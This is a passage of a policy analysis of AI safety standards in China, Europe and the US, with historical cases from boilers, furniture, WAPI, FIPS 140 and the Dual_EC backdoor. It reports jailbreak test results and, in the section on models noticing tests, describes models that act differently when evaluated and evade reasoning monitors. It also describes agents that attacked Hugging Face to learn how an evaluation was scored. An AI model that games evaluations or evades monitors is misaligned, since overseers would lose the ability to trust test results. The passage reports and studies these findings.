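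Expertise is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its own assessment of frontier risks, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), and one co-author, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's AI safety working group. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) noted that Chinese developers had not systematically adopted tests for dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek has since commissioned one outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed in advance, and DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings.

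### Chinese and American models on the same tests

If standards make models safer, Chinese and American models should score differently on the same test. The results depend heavily on what the test measures.

*ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in education, seems to give mixed support for the Chinese approach. Chinese models scored 94.7% to 99.7% on its refusal tasks, compared with 39.5% to 50.4% for American ones, but some of these tasks concern region-specific content that Chinese developers have more reason to block. On resistance to adversarial attacks, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Claude 90.2%, while several Chinese models scored between 40% and 70%.

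American government tests of misuse suggest the opposite. In 2025 NIST's evaluation centre, then called CAISI, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted uses in 95% to 100% of tests, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The American models complied in 5% to 12%.

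CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a newer Chinese model. One test used 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, first on their own and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. However, it never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop a working exploit but had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones.

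CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, while it tested the American models as services with the developers' additional safety filters switched on. This is a fair way to measure what an attacker can obtain, since Z.ai's filters do not come with the weights, but a poor way to compare how well the companies trained their models. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results.

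American safeguards also fail under pressure. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a test by the Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress. Investigators who pretended to be planning violence tried four leading American chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, and all four gave usable plans for bombing a target and for attacking the electricity grid within 12 hours. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier.

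There is less to compare for loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a Concordia AI platform that tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers worldwide. In May 2026, Concordia reported in *AI Safety in China* that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, though part of that increase could come from the new version of the platform launched in July.

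None of these studies can isolate the effect of standards. The Chinese models differ from the American ones in openness, filters, budgets and abilities, and GB/T 45654 did not require them to resist most of the misuse that CAISI tests. The American developers had no mandatory test to pass either, so a federal standard can't explain why their models refused more.

Companies under the same rules also differ widely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave Anthropic a C+ and xAI an F, although both are American. Mistral signed the EU Code but had the lowest score of the nine companies graded. These results suggest that a company's own priorities matter a great deal, though the index also covers governance and transparency, so it does not directly measure how models behave.

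A more informative study would test the same developer's models before and after a standard took effect. Another would compare a company's filed Chinese service with the version of the same model it offers abroad, asking both the same questions in the same languages.

### Models that notice the test

All the statistics above depend on a model behaving the same way in a test as in ordinary use. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), described more signs that the model had detected it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that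 read its reasoning.

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, adding more questions does not help much. A thousand good answers would all depend on the model recognising the test, so they are not independent trials, and the 3/n upper bound on its failure rate no longer applies. Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but NAAIMES warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

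Agents can interfere with a test more directly. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation at the time (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

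Whichever route produces a test, keeping its questions secret, as in the American benchmark, may not stop an agent from attacking the scoring system. A standard for testing agents therefore has to cover the security of the test environment as well as the tasks.

### Is it too early to standardise?

Some experts think the science is too immature for standards. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy calls the science of AI alignment and control "mostly nonexistent". Current tests check for known risks, and he expects them to fail once systems become more creative than their designers. On this view, an official test would give false assurance, and developers would train for it instead of looking for new dangers. The network chose to leave agents and red teaming out of its first guide, which lends the argument some support.

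The usual reply is that governments and companies already base decisions on these tests. Kaur compares the tests with early drug trials, in which a lack of visible side effects in a few patients counted as evidence of safety. Disasters such as thalidomide led to larger trials with plans registered in advance. Kaur argues that it would be cheaper to formalise AI testing before a comparable failure. Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* likewise calls for public, standardised tools, because the ability to check AI systems is growing more slowly than their capabilities.

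Each side is right about a different part of the test. Committees know enough to require repeated runs, held-out questions, human checks of automated judges, and accurate margins of error. A standard with only these rules would have exposed many weak evaluations, and it wouldn't go out of date with the next model. Numerical pass marks are defensible for common harms, provided someone other than the developer chooses the questions. For agents and rare catastrophes, no fixed test can yet justify a certificate of safety.

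Waiting for better science will not solve the cost problem, either. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. Information about one such vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000. ExploitBench, the public benchmark that CAISI used, contains 41 known vulnerabilities, so an equally large benchmark of unpublished ones could cost $2 million to $4 million before any testing.

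## Who gets a say, and can outsiders check the result?

China's standard requires 90% of a chatbot's answers to be acceptable and counts answers that harm the national image as unacceptable. A European standard for recruitment software may have to specify how often the software is allowed to wrongly reject women. These decisions involve more than technical judgment, so it matters who makes them and who has a chance to object.

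The case for consensus standards rests on open participation and a right of appeal. People may accept a rule more readily if they had a chance to change it, but only those who take part get that chance.

The case for state direction rests on public authority and results. A ministry is supposed to act for everyone, including people with no representative at standards meetings, and the public knows whom to blame if the test fails. In a democracy, voters can also replace a government that chose a bad standard. Because Chinese citizens lack that power, the case for state direction in China depends more on results. The test exists, companies take it, and the authorities act against services that skip it.

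The World Trade Organization (WTO) provides an outside yardstick. In 2000, its committee on technical barriers to trade agreed on six principles for international standards:

- **Transparency:** publish the work programme, drafts and final texts, and leave time for comments.
- **Openness:** let the relevant bodies of all WTO members take part at every stage, without discrimination.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** favour no supplier, country or region, and try to reconcile conflicting views.
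- **Effectiveness and relevance:** respond to real regulatory and market needs, and keep up with science and technology.
- **Coherence:** avoid duplicating or contradicting the work of other international bodies.
- **Development dimension:** help developing countries take part.

These principles apply directly to ISO and the IEC, but only by analogy to TC260 or to JTC 21, the European AI committee. The European bodies have at least accepted the principles of openness and transparency, which their 2003 cooperation guidelines with the Commission repeat.

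### Counting the people in the room

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people who said they took part. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
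| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work, so this method may overcount them. It also missed many members. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the business share would range from 39% if none of the missing 57 worked for a company or consultancy to 68% if all of them did.

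Official statements do not settle whether most participants come from industry. In a January 2025 response, the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The second statement relied on a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025.

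Both statements could be true. The membership may have changed, or industry experts may have been less likely to fill in the form. Some of the "independents" could also be self-employed consultants. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the results are on a CEN-CENELEC platform that requires a login.

The national standards bodies cast the formal votes, so counting the experts who take part doesn't show how the votes are distributed. But the working groups write the text, and a company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. Camille Dornier, who used to follow JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that she had seen an expert from one company defend a comment by a colleague in another country's delegation. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have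 the same line manager. Consultants do not have to say publicly who pays them.

Smaller interests hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission points out that far more specialists in law and fundamental rights take part in this work than in other work on product safety.

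Foreign companies are well represented too. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members that Corporate Europe Observatory found worked for American companies. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees among them, and another four members worked for Huawei. One JTC 21 expert complained of being the only European in some meetings. Critics tend to want both wider participation and more European control, but a committee open to any company with a European office will have trouble providing both.

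Less is public about SC 42, the international AI committee. ISO's list of participating countries does not show where the individual experts work. Corporate Europe Observatory suggested to the Commission that small companies, academics and civil society had less representation at ISO than in Europe. The Commission did not dispute this, but replied that strong participation by European experts had kept some international standards in line with European interests.

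### The price of a seat

Experts join JTC 21 through national standards bodies, which may charge a membership fee, but the experts' time probably costs more. JTC 21 dates from June 2021 and held its thirteenth plenary meeting in November 2025, which works out to about three plenaries a year, in addition to working group meetings. The thirteenth took four days in Copenhagen and drew around 200 registered participants, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This is a routine expense for a large technology company but not for a charity with five employees.

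The EU subsidises four organisations that represent small companies, consumers, workers and the environment. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year on average, which has to cover all their standards work, from toys to chatbots. A Commission evaluation found that the money offset most of their costs, but that they still struggled with the length of the standards process and with having to work through many separate national bodies.

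The emergency measures of October 2025 made this imbalance harder to correct, because CEN-CENELEC assigned the most delayed drafts to people who had already found the time and money to attend. That was a sensible way to save time, but it left newcomers with little influence over the wording.

The committee's confidentiality rules also make its work hard for outsiders to follow. ETUC tells its readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards bodies for details. Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the organisations involved. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a code of conduct under which participants may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of others. The full sentence applies only to people who use information from outside the official minutes without consent. Even so, one non-profit participant believed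 the rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee.

JTC 21 has done more than most committees to explain itself. It has a public website, and ETUC's newsletter has about 500 subscribers. In 2024 its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published an overview of several dozen work items, a step he called highly unusual. Anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry, but by then the working group has made most of the important choices. Outsiders cannot read the minutes to learn why it rejected the alternatives.

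### Part of the law, but for sale

Standards bodies earn money by selling their texts. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made this harder to defend for harmonised standards.

The first began when a youth centre in Dublin cracked. James Elliott Construction had built it using crushed rock from Irish Asphalt, and blamed the damage on pyrite in the rock. The dispute depended partly on an Irish standard that implemented a European harmonised one. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU court whether it could interpret a text written by a private body.

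In October 2016 the Court of Justice answered that it could, because a harmonised standard is part of EU law. The Commission requests the standard, monitors the work and cites the finished standard in the Official Journal, which gives it legal effects. The standard was still voluntary, and the Irish court could accept other evidence about the rock. But the Commission could no longer treat harmonised standards as entirely private.

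In the second case, which followed from the first, Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes laws and standards online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly about toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards bodies, and won in the lower court. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to be able to read the law.

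The ruling gives people a right to ask for a standard, which is less convenient than finding it on a website. A reply from the European Commission (2025) shows that one group of clients asked for several standards through their lawyer in May 2024 and by November were applying for a review of how the Commission had handled the request. A small company that needs to test its software next month might well buy the standard instead.

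The AI standard EN 18286 became part of EU law when the Commission cited it in October 2026, so the ruling should now cover it. Drafts of the other AI standards are still confidential, and the Commission argues that neither the drafts nor the meeting minutes count as law. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the court had not decided whether an overriding public interest might also exist in disclosing minutes and lists of participants. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so the ruling does not provide free access to it.

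### What the Ombudsman found

Corporate Europe Observatory took its criticisms to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. The Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the complaint had to be about the Commission's supervision of them. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* announced the investigation that September.

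The group wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. Specifically, it asked the Commission to:

- publish the affiliations of the experts
- make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent
- publish minutes and working documents
- improve the balance between business and other interests

The Commission replied that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 had the same rule, companies that provide AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. This is a good reason not to copy the expert-group rules in full, but a poor reason not to publish affiliations, because Microsoft's engineers could stay on the committee even if the public knew they worked for Microsoft. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess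 its effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

The Commission also said it held no documents showing who the experts worked for. The membership list on CEN-CENELEC's platform gives only the national body that appointed each person. The Commission's department for digital policy told the campaigners that it did not receive agendas or minutes "directly". However, five officials in the unit that supervises the AI Act can log in to JTC 21's folders, and the Commission had earlier said the minutes were on the platform.

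The Commission made a stronger case that it controls the content. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on the committee. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft AI standard and found several problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail. After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object, but the Commission decides what to do about the objection.

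Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, its reviews of the standards were meaningful, and it was working to bring in more civil society groups.

Anjinho was less satisfied with the standards bodies' transparency. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome two days later. She encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. These are not binding, but Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026) reported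 that EU institutions had followed 78% of the Ombudsman's suggestions.

More pressure from the Commission could create a different problem by damaging the integrity and legitimacy of European standards. Hennessy and Mügge warn of this in *European standardization in flux*, which describes how the EU can steer standards bodies through means ranging from funding and persuasion to withdrawing their authority. A committee can hardly claim consensus if officials decide what it may conclude. Publishing a list of names would not raise this problem, so it is one of the easier reforms to support.

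### How open is the Chinese process?

On paper, the Chinese procedure compares well with the European one. The public can comment on both the proposed project and the draft, and anyone could read the full draft of GB/T 45654 during its comment period. By contrast, a JTC 21 working draft is confidential until the public enquiry.

Chinese national standards also list the organisations that drafted them. In a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Zhu found that companies and academic research institutes had drafted all the national AI standards then in force, and described the process as "enterprise-led and state-guided". Some Chinese research institutes belong to ministries, so the state may still have been involved in the drafting. Outsiders may find it easier to check which companies helped write a Chinese standard than a European one, though the list does not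 show what each company asked for.

The final texts have been harder to get. The Standardization Law requires free publication of mandatory standards and requires the state to promote free access to recommended ones. But CSET concluded in December 2025 that China had taken "a step backward in transparency", with the full texts of new generative AI safety standards often appearing months late. GB/T 45654 became public about two months after China issued it, and CSET could still find only drafts of the related standards on training data and data annotation.

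This is a more serious failing than closed committee minutes, because a company has to know a standard's requirements to comply with it but doesn't have to know who argued for them. The drafts are only a partial substitute, since TC260 changes its texts between versions. It dropped the rule on registered foundation models, for example. Chinese companies with contacts on the committee could presumably find out what had changed, but a foreign company or an independent researcher would have found this harder.

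Chinese law promises foreign-invested companies equal participation in standards work, but Zhu calls foreign involvement in drafting AI standards "rare". His examples, Microsoft and IBM, contributed to a 2021 white paper on AI standardisation rather than to a standard. Practice may have changed since his paper, which dates from about 2024, but WG9's leaders all come from Chinese institutions, which suggests that foreign companies still have little chance to take part.

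The largest obstacle to acceptance abroad is the content of the Chinese standards, especially the tests for "socialist core values". Zhu expects the EU to be less willing to adopt Chinese norms that clash with European values. For example, a chatbot could pass the Chinese tests because it refuses to discuss how a government might lose power, which a European regulator would consider a defect.

Another country could more easily adopt other parts of the standard. It could copy the minimum sample sizes, the monthly updates, and the paired tests for refusing too little and too much, and then write its own list of harms. It could also keep some of the Chinese categories, such as discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets.

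### Does legitimacy affect compliance?

There is little direct evidence on whether companies follow a standard more closely when they had a say in it. A good study would compare how well companies that had a say and similar companies that did not follow the same standard. Without such a study, it is easy to mistake the effect of a penalty for the effect of a fair procedure.

China shows that companies can be brought into formal compliance with a standard without having a vote on it. Even Apple filed, despite having little influence over the rules. Companies want access to the Chinese market, so they would probably file even if the procedure were much less open. Legitimacy may matter more for work that officials cannot easily check, such as looking for dangers that are not on the list. Chinese laboratories reportedly treat safety as a compliance obligation, but commercial pressure could explain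 that just as well.

Participation doesn't guarantee agreement. Meta refused to sign Europe's Code of Practice despite the open drafting, and since it objected to the content, a fairer procedure would probably not have changed its decision.

The evidence on foreign acceptance is somewhat better. A fair international procedure helps, but regulators also care about a standard's content. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act because of its content, even though it had gone through the international voting process. Chinese experts planned to rewrite the technical details of an international framework for domestic use.

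The procedure used to develop a standard can also decide whether it counts as international in trade law. WTO members are supposed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. The WTO's Appellate Body applied the principle of openness in 2012, in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels. It found that the standard in question was not international because countries could join the organization behind it only by invitation.

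By the same reasoning, China could not expect other WTO members to treat a TC260 standard as international, and neither could the EU with one from JTC 21. Each would first have to take its standard to a more open body such as ISO, where other countries could change it. Foreign regulators cannot even decide whether to accept the classified American benchmark, because they are not allowed to see it.

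## What do other regulated industries show?

The AI rules in China, Europe and the United States are too new for anyone to know whether they make models safer. Standards for boilers, bedroom furniture, wireless networks and encryption have longer histories, which show some of the ways a standard can gain force or fail. These four cases are not a representative sample. Three are American, and all four are well documented because people died, governments quarrelled or a scandal broke. Standards that quietly worked or had no effect leave less of a record.

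### Boilers: engineers write, states enforce

American steam boilers exploded more than 2,000 times in the 1880s, or about 200 times a year, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so on average at least one in 500 exploded each year. Many owners raised the pressure in their boilers to get more work out of them.

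Voluntary boiler standards preceded state rules. According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, ASME published a code for testing boilers in 1884, and the manufacturers' association adopted an insurance company's specifications five years later. In March 1905, a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. A five-member board wrote the state's boiler rules, which appeared in 1908. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* credits Massachusetts with setting up the board, while the society's other history, *One Code*, credits ASME.

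ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write a boiler code that every state could use. Its members included two professors, two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer and an insurance engineer. Some manufacturers opposed limits on pressure, railway managers wanted different inspection rules, and a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The first edition, dated 1914, came out in 1915, ten years after the Brockton explosion. Most US states and Canadian provinces later wrote the code into law.

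At first, boiler manufacturers had to satisfy each state separately. A campaigner for uniform laws described one boiler that carried 22 stamps. In 1919 state officials founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to enforce the ASME code, with the aim of "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". By 1924 the board had 338 commissioned inspectors, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp.

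Boilers became much safer. Insurance records quoted in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* show 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people, although ASME counts 159 explosions. From 1992 to 2001, accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels killed 127 people in North America, or just under 13 a year, according to ACHR News' *Boiler accident reports*. Annual deaths fell by about 95% between the two periods, even though the later figure covers a larger area and more kinds of equipment.

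The code was not the only reason boilers became safer. Steel had begun to replace wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900, and by the 1930s manufacturers were X-raying their welds. Comparing states that adopted the code early with similar states that waited would give better evidence of the code's effect.

This arrangement could work for AI. Legislators created the duty, a committee representing different interests wrote the standard, and inspectors with the same qualification checked compliance in different states. Developers who face different safety laws in California, New York and Illinois might welcome something similar.

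An AI standard's effect on catastrophic risks would be much harder to detect than a boiler rule's effect on explosions. If a rule had cut boiler explosions from 200 a year to 100, anyone could have seen the difference within a year or two. Suppose that AI would cause a catastrophe once in 20 years on average without a standard, and that a good standard would halve the risk. If catastrophes occur independently, the standard would raise the chance of getting through 20 years without one from about 37% (e⁻¹) to 61% (e⁻⁰·⁵). Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the standard had helped. Common harms, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, are more like boiler explosions in this respect.

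### Furniture: Congress sets the criteria

A chest of drawers can fall on a small child who climbs it. ASTM International, a private standards body, had a voluntary standard to prevent this, F2057, but critics had long considered it too weak. In November 2022 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator, published a mandatory rule. A month later the STURDY Act allowed an improved consensus standard to replace that rule.

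The Act required tests that simulate a child of up to 60 pounds (27 kg), the force of a child's movements, carpet, full drawers and several open drawers. If ASTM or a similar body published a suitable standard within 60 days, the Commission had to adopt it. Otherwise, the Commission had until the end of 2023 to issue its own rule. The dates below are from the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023).

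| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2022 | President Biden signs the STURDY Act |
| 6 February 2023 | ASTM publishes a revised F2057, three weeks before the deadline |
| 19 April 2023 | The Commission votes 3–1 to adopt it |
| 1 September 2023 | The standard becomes mandatory for newly made furniture |

Eight months from law to binding test is very fast, but the Commission's staff had been working with manufacturers, consumer groups and safety specialists for more than five years. The deadline probably worked so well because they had already done most of the technical work.

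The three tests are simple. In the first, the tester loads the drawers, opens them all and waits 30 seconds. In the second, the tester pulls the unit horizontally with 10 pounds of force for at least 10 seconds. In the third, the tester tilts the unit forward with a block 0.43 inches thick, to imitate carpet, and puts 60 pounds on the edge of an open drawer. The unit passes if it stays upright.

The campaign group Parents Against Tip-overs and the furniture industry's trade association jointly asked the Commission to adopt the standard. But Commissioner Richard Trumka called the decision to adopt it a "grave error" that increased children's risk of death. Under the Act, the ASTM standard replaced the Commission's own rule, which never took effect.

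The Commission also has some control over later versions of the standard. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Clothing Storage Units*, its regulation identifies the latest edition of F2057 that it has accepted. After December 2027, the Commission can also strengthen the requirements itself. Any effect on injuries will be gradual, because the rule covers only units made after 1 September 2023 and families keep old furniture for years.

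Congress could write these criteria because the danger was easy to describe and measure. Sixty pounds is about the weight of a large six-year-old. The Commission could exempt furniture weighing less than 30 pounds because it knew of no deaths or serious injuries involving units that light. Legislators have no comparable accident record for deciding how much computing power makes an AI model dangerous.

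The Act also required tests to be "objective, repeatable, reproducible, and measurable". Lawmakers could require the same of a test for whether AI models refuse common harmful requests, and expect a committee to produce one. But a committee given 60 days to write a test for loss of control would probably produce either a vague text or a precise test of the wrong thing.

### WAPI: a mandatory standard that China withdrew

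China tried to make a security standard binding even faster. In May 2003 it issued two mandatory standards that would require wireless networking equipment to use WAPI, a Chinese encryption system, from 1 December. A Chinese industry group had developed WAPI to fix what it considered security flaws in Wi-Fi. The group had some reason for concern, since the IEEE, which wrote the Wi-Fi standard, was also developing a more secure version.

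WAPI's licensing terms caused more trouble than its technology. Anyone could download the Wi-Fi standard for free, but WAPI was proprietary. Cromer explains in *China's WAPI Policy* that a foreign manufacturer had to obtain it through one of about two dozen Chinese companies chosen by the government. Some of those companies were potential competitors, and manufacturers feared they would demand high fees or trade secrets.

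*Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004) describes the campaign against the rule from an American industry lobby's perspective. China first postponed the rule to June 2004. In March, the US trade representative and the secretaries of state and commerce warned the Chinese government in a letter that the forced partnerships appeared to breach China's trade commitments. Intel said it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China. On 21 April, China suspended the rule indefinitely, 11 months after issuing the standards.

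WAPI's supporters then sought international approval. Government Technology reported that their delegation walked out of a meeting in Frankfurt in February 2005, alleging that the IEEE was breaking ISO's rules. InformationWeek reported that only 22% of members supported WAPI in the ballot that ended in March 2006, while 86% supported the IEEE's improved version, and that voters worried about WAPI's lack of openness. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* gives a different count for WAPI, eight of 25 members, which is also far short of two thirds, and reports that WAPI's supporters accused the Americans of "dirty tricks".

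Because the mandate never took effect, nobody learned whether it would have made Chinese networks safer. But the case shows that a government may be unable to enforce a mandatory standard if foreign suppliers and governments refuse to accept it.

China's chatbot rules are less exposed to this kind of pressure. Manufacturers want to sell the same wireless chip everywhere, but a chatbot company can filter answers differently in each country. Cromer relies on the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers goods, while a chatbot is mostly a service. TC260 also lets companies run their own tests, so a foreign provider does not have to hand its model to a competitor.

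WAPI is a closer parallel for standards on how AI agents connect to outside tools, because those connections have to work across borders. China's industry ministry plans a standard on the security of one widely used protocol for these connections. If that standard became mandatory and required a Chinese version of the protocol, it could easily lead to a dispute like the one in 2004.

### FIPS 140: a year in the queue

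The US government uses its buying power to enforce FIPS 140, NIST's standard for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that encrypts data). Federal agencies that need encryption must use modules that have passed validation. NIST treats data encrypted by any other module as "unprotected plaintext", however good the encryption is.

A vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test its module. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate, normally valid for five years. Purchasing rules alone have led companies around the world to take part. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 24 November 2026 includes Apple, Google and Samsung, as well as Alibaba and the Chinese camera maker Hikvision.

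The government's part of the process has been slow. NIST admitted to a "significant backlog" in September 2020, the month it began accepting modules for the current version, FIPS 140-3. By February 2024 only 19 modules had passed under that version, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. Because it was short of reviewers, NIST introduced interim certificates, which lasted two years and involved a less rigorous review, as atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) explains.

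Lawlor (2025), who works for a testing laboratory, estimated that about 15 people were handling 236 modules in September 2025. The most recent 30 validations took an average of 348 days, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026), although NIST had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. By late November 2026 there were 182 modules in process, and 12 of them were listed as waiting for a review to begin. Eight of the 12 had been listed for less than a month. The other four, all from the same manufacturer, had been listed since 2025.

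Automation may shorten the wait further. Reviewers used to read hundreds of pages, some in files they could not search. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues) describes a system in which laboratories submit evidence in a structured form that software can check. NIST's eventual goal is to finish a validation in days.

If a vendor fixes a security flaw in a validated module, the certificate still covers only the old version. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016), last updated on 4 December 2026, nevertheless "strongly" recommends installing the fix and then seeking a fast-track validation. Until the new version is validated, an agency may therefore have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a patched one without a certificate.

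AI developers would face this choice all the time, because they change models, filters and instructions far more often than most vendors rewrite their encryption. A review that took 348 days might finish after the developer had replaced the model. A regulator could instead approve the developer's testing process and require new tests only for important changes. It would then need to define "important" well, since a small change to a model's training can affect its behaviour in unexpected places.

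Certificates for components have limits too. NIST does not guarantee that a product uses a validated module correctly, just as tests of an AI model may miss problems in the applications built on it.

### Dual_EC: when the standard itself is unsafe

More than 50 validated cryptographic modules contained a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which almost certainly should never have become a standard. Random number generators produce the secret keys used in encryption, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can defeat most of the encryption that relies on it.

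Dual_EC uses two public points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number, s. In simplified form, it calculates its output from sQ and its next secret number from sP. Suppose whoever chose the points made sure that P = dQ and kept the number d. That person can recover sQ from the output and multiply it by d to get sP, because d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. This reveals the next secret number and all later output. The generator discards a few bits of each output, but too few to prevent the attack.

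The US National Security Agency (NSA) proposed the generator and supplied the points. X9, an industry committee, added it to a draft consensus standard in 2003, and NIST included it in its own guidance in 2006. Researchers had pointed out the possible backdoor in 2005, and others showed in 2006 that the output was not properly random. Discarding more bits would have solved both problems, but the NSA argued that this was unnecessary.

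*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes outside experts' assessments of what had gone wrong. One expert, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, considered it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a backdoor in the generator. He believed that NIST had acted in good faith but deferred to the NSA, partly because it had no expert on elliptic curves at the time. The US Defense Department already used the generator, which was another reason not to change it. NIST let users generate their own points, but a module had to include the NSA's points to pass validation.

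The consensus committee had not caught the problem either. Felten observed that such committees work by compromise and often accept a proposal from one determined member if it seems harmless. NIST then relied too heavily on the committee's text. The two reviews gave less protection than they appeared to because the same agency had influenced both.

NIST advised against using Dual_EC in September 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to weaken encryption products and standards. It withdrew its support the following April, about eight years after publishing the guidance that supported the generator. Many experts had already avoided it, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014), but the affair damaged NIST's reputation for neutrality.

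Excluding the NSA altogether would have had drawbacks, since Felten credits it with strengthening earlier standards, including a 1970s encryption standard. But its secrecy also cast doubt on work that was probably sound. The NSA had chosen the "seed" numbers behind another set of widely used curves, and some people suspected a second backdoor. NIST told the experts in 2014 that researchers knew of no class of weak curves large enough to make such a backdoor practical. Felten found no evidence of one, but still advised NIST to generate new curves in public to remove any doubt.

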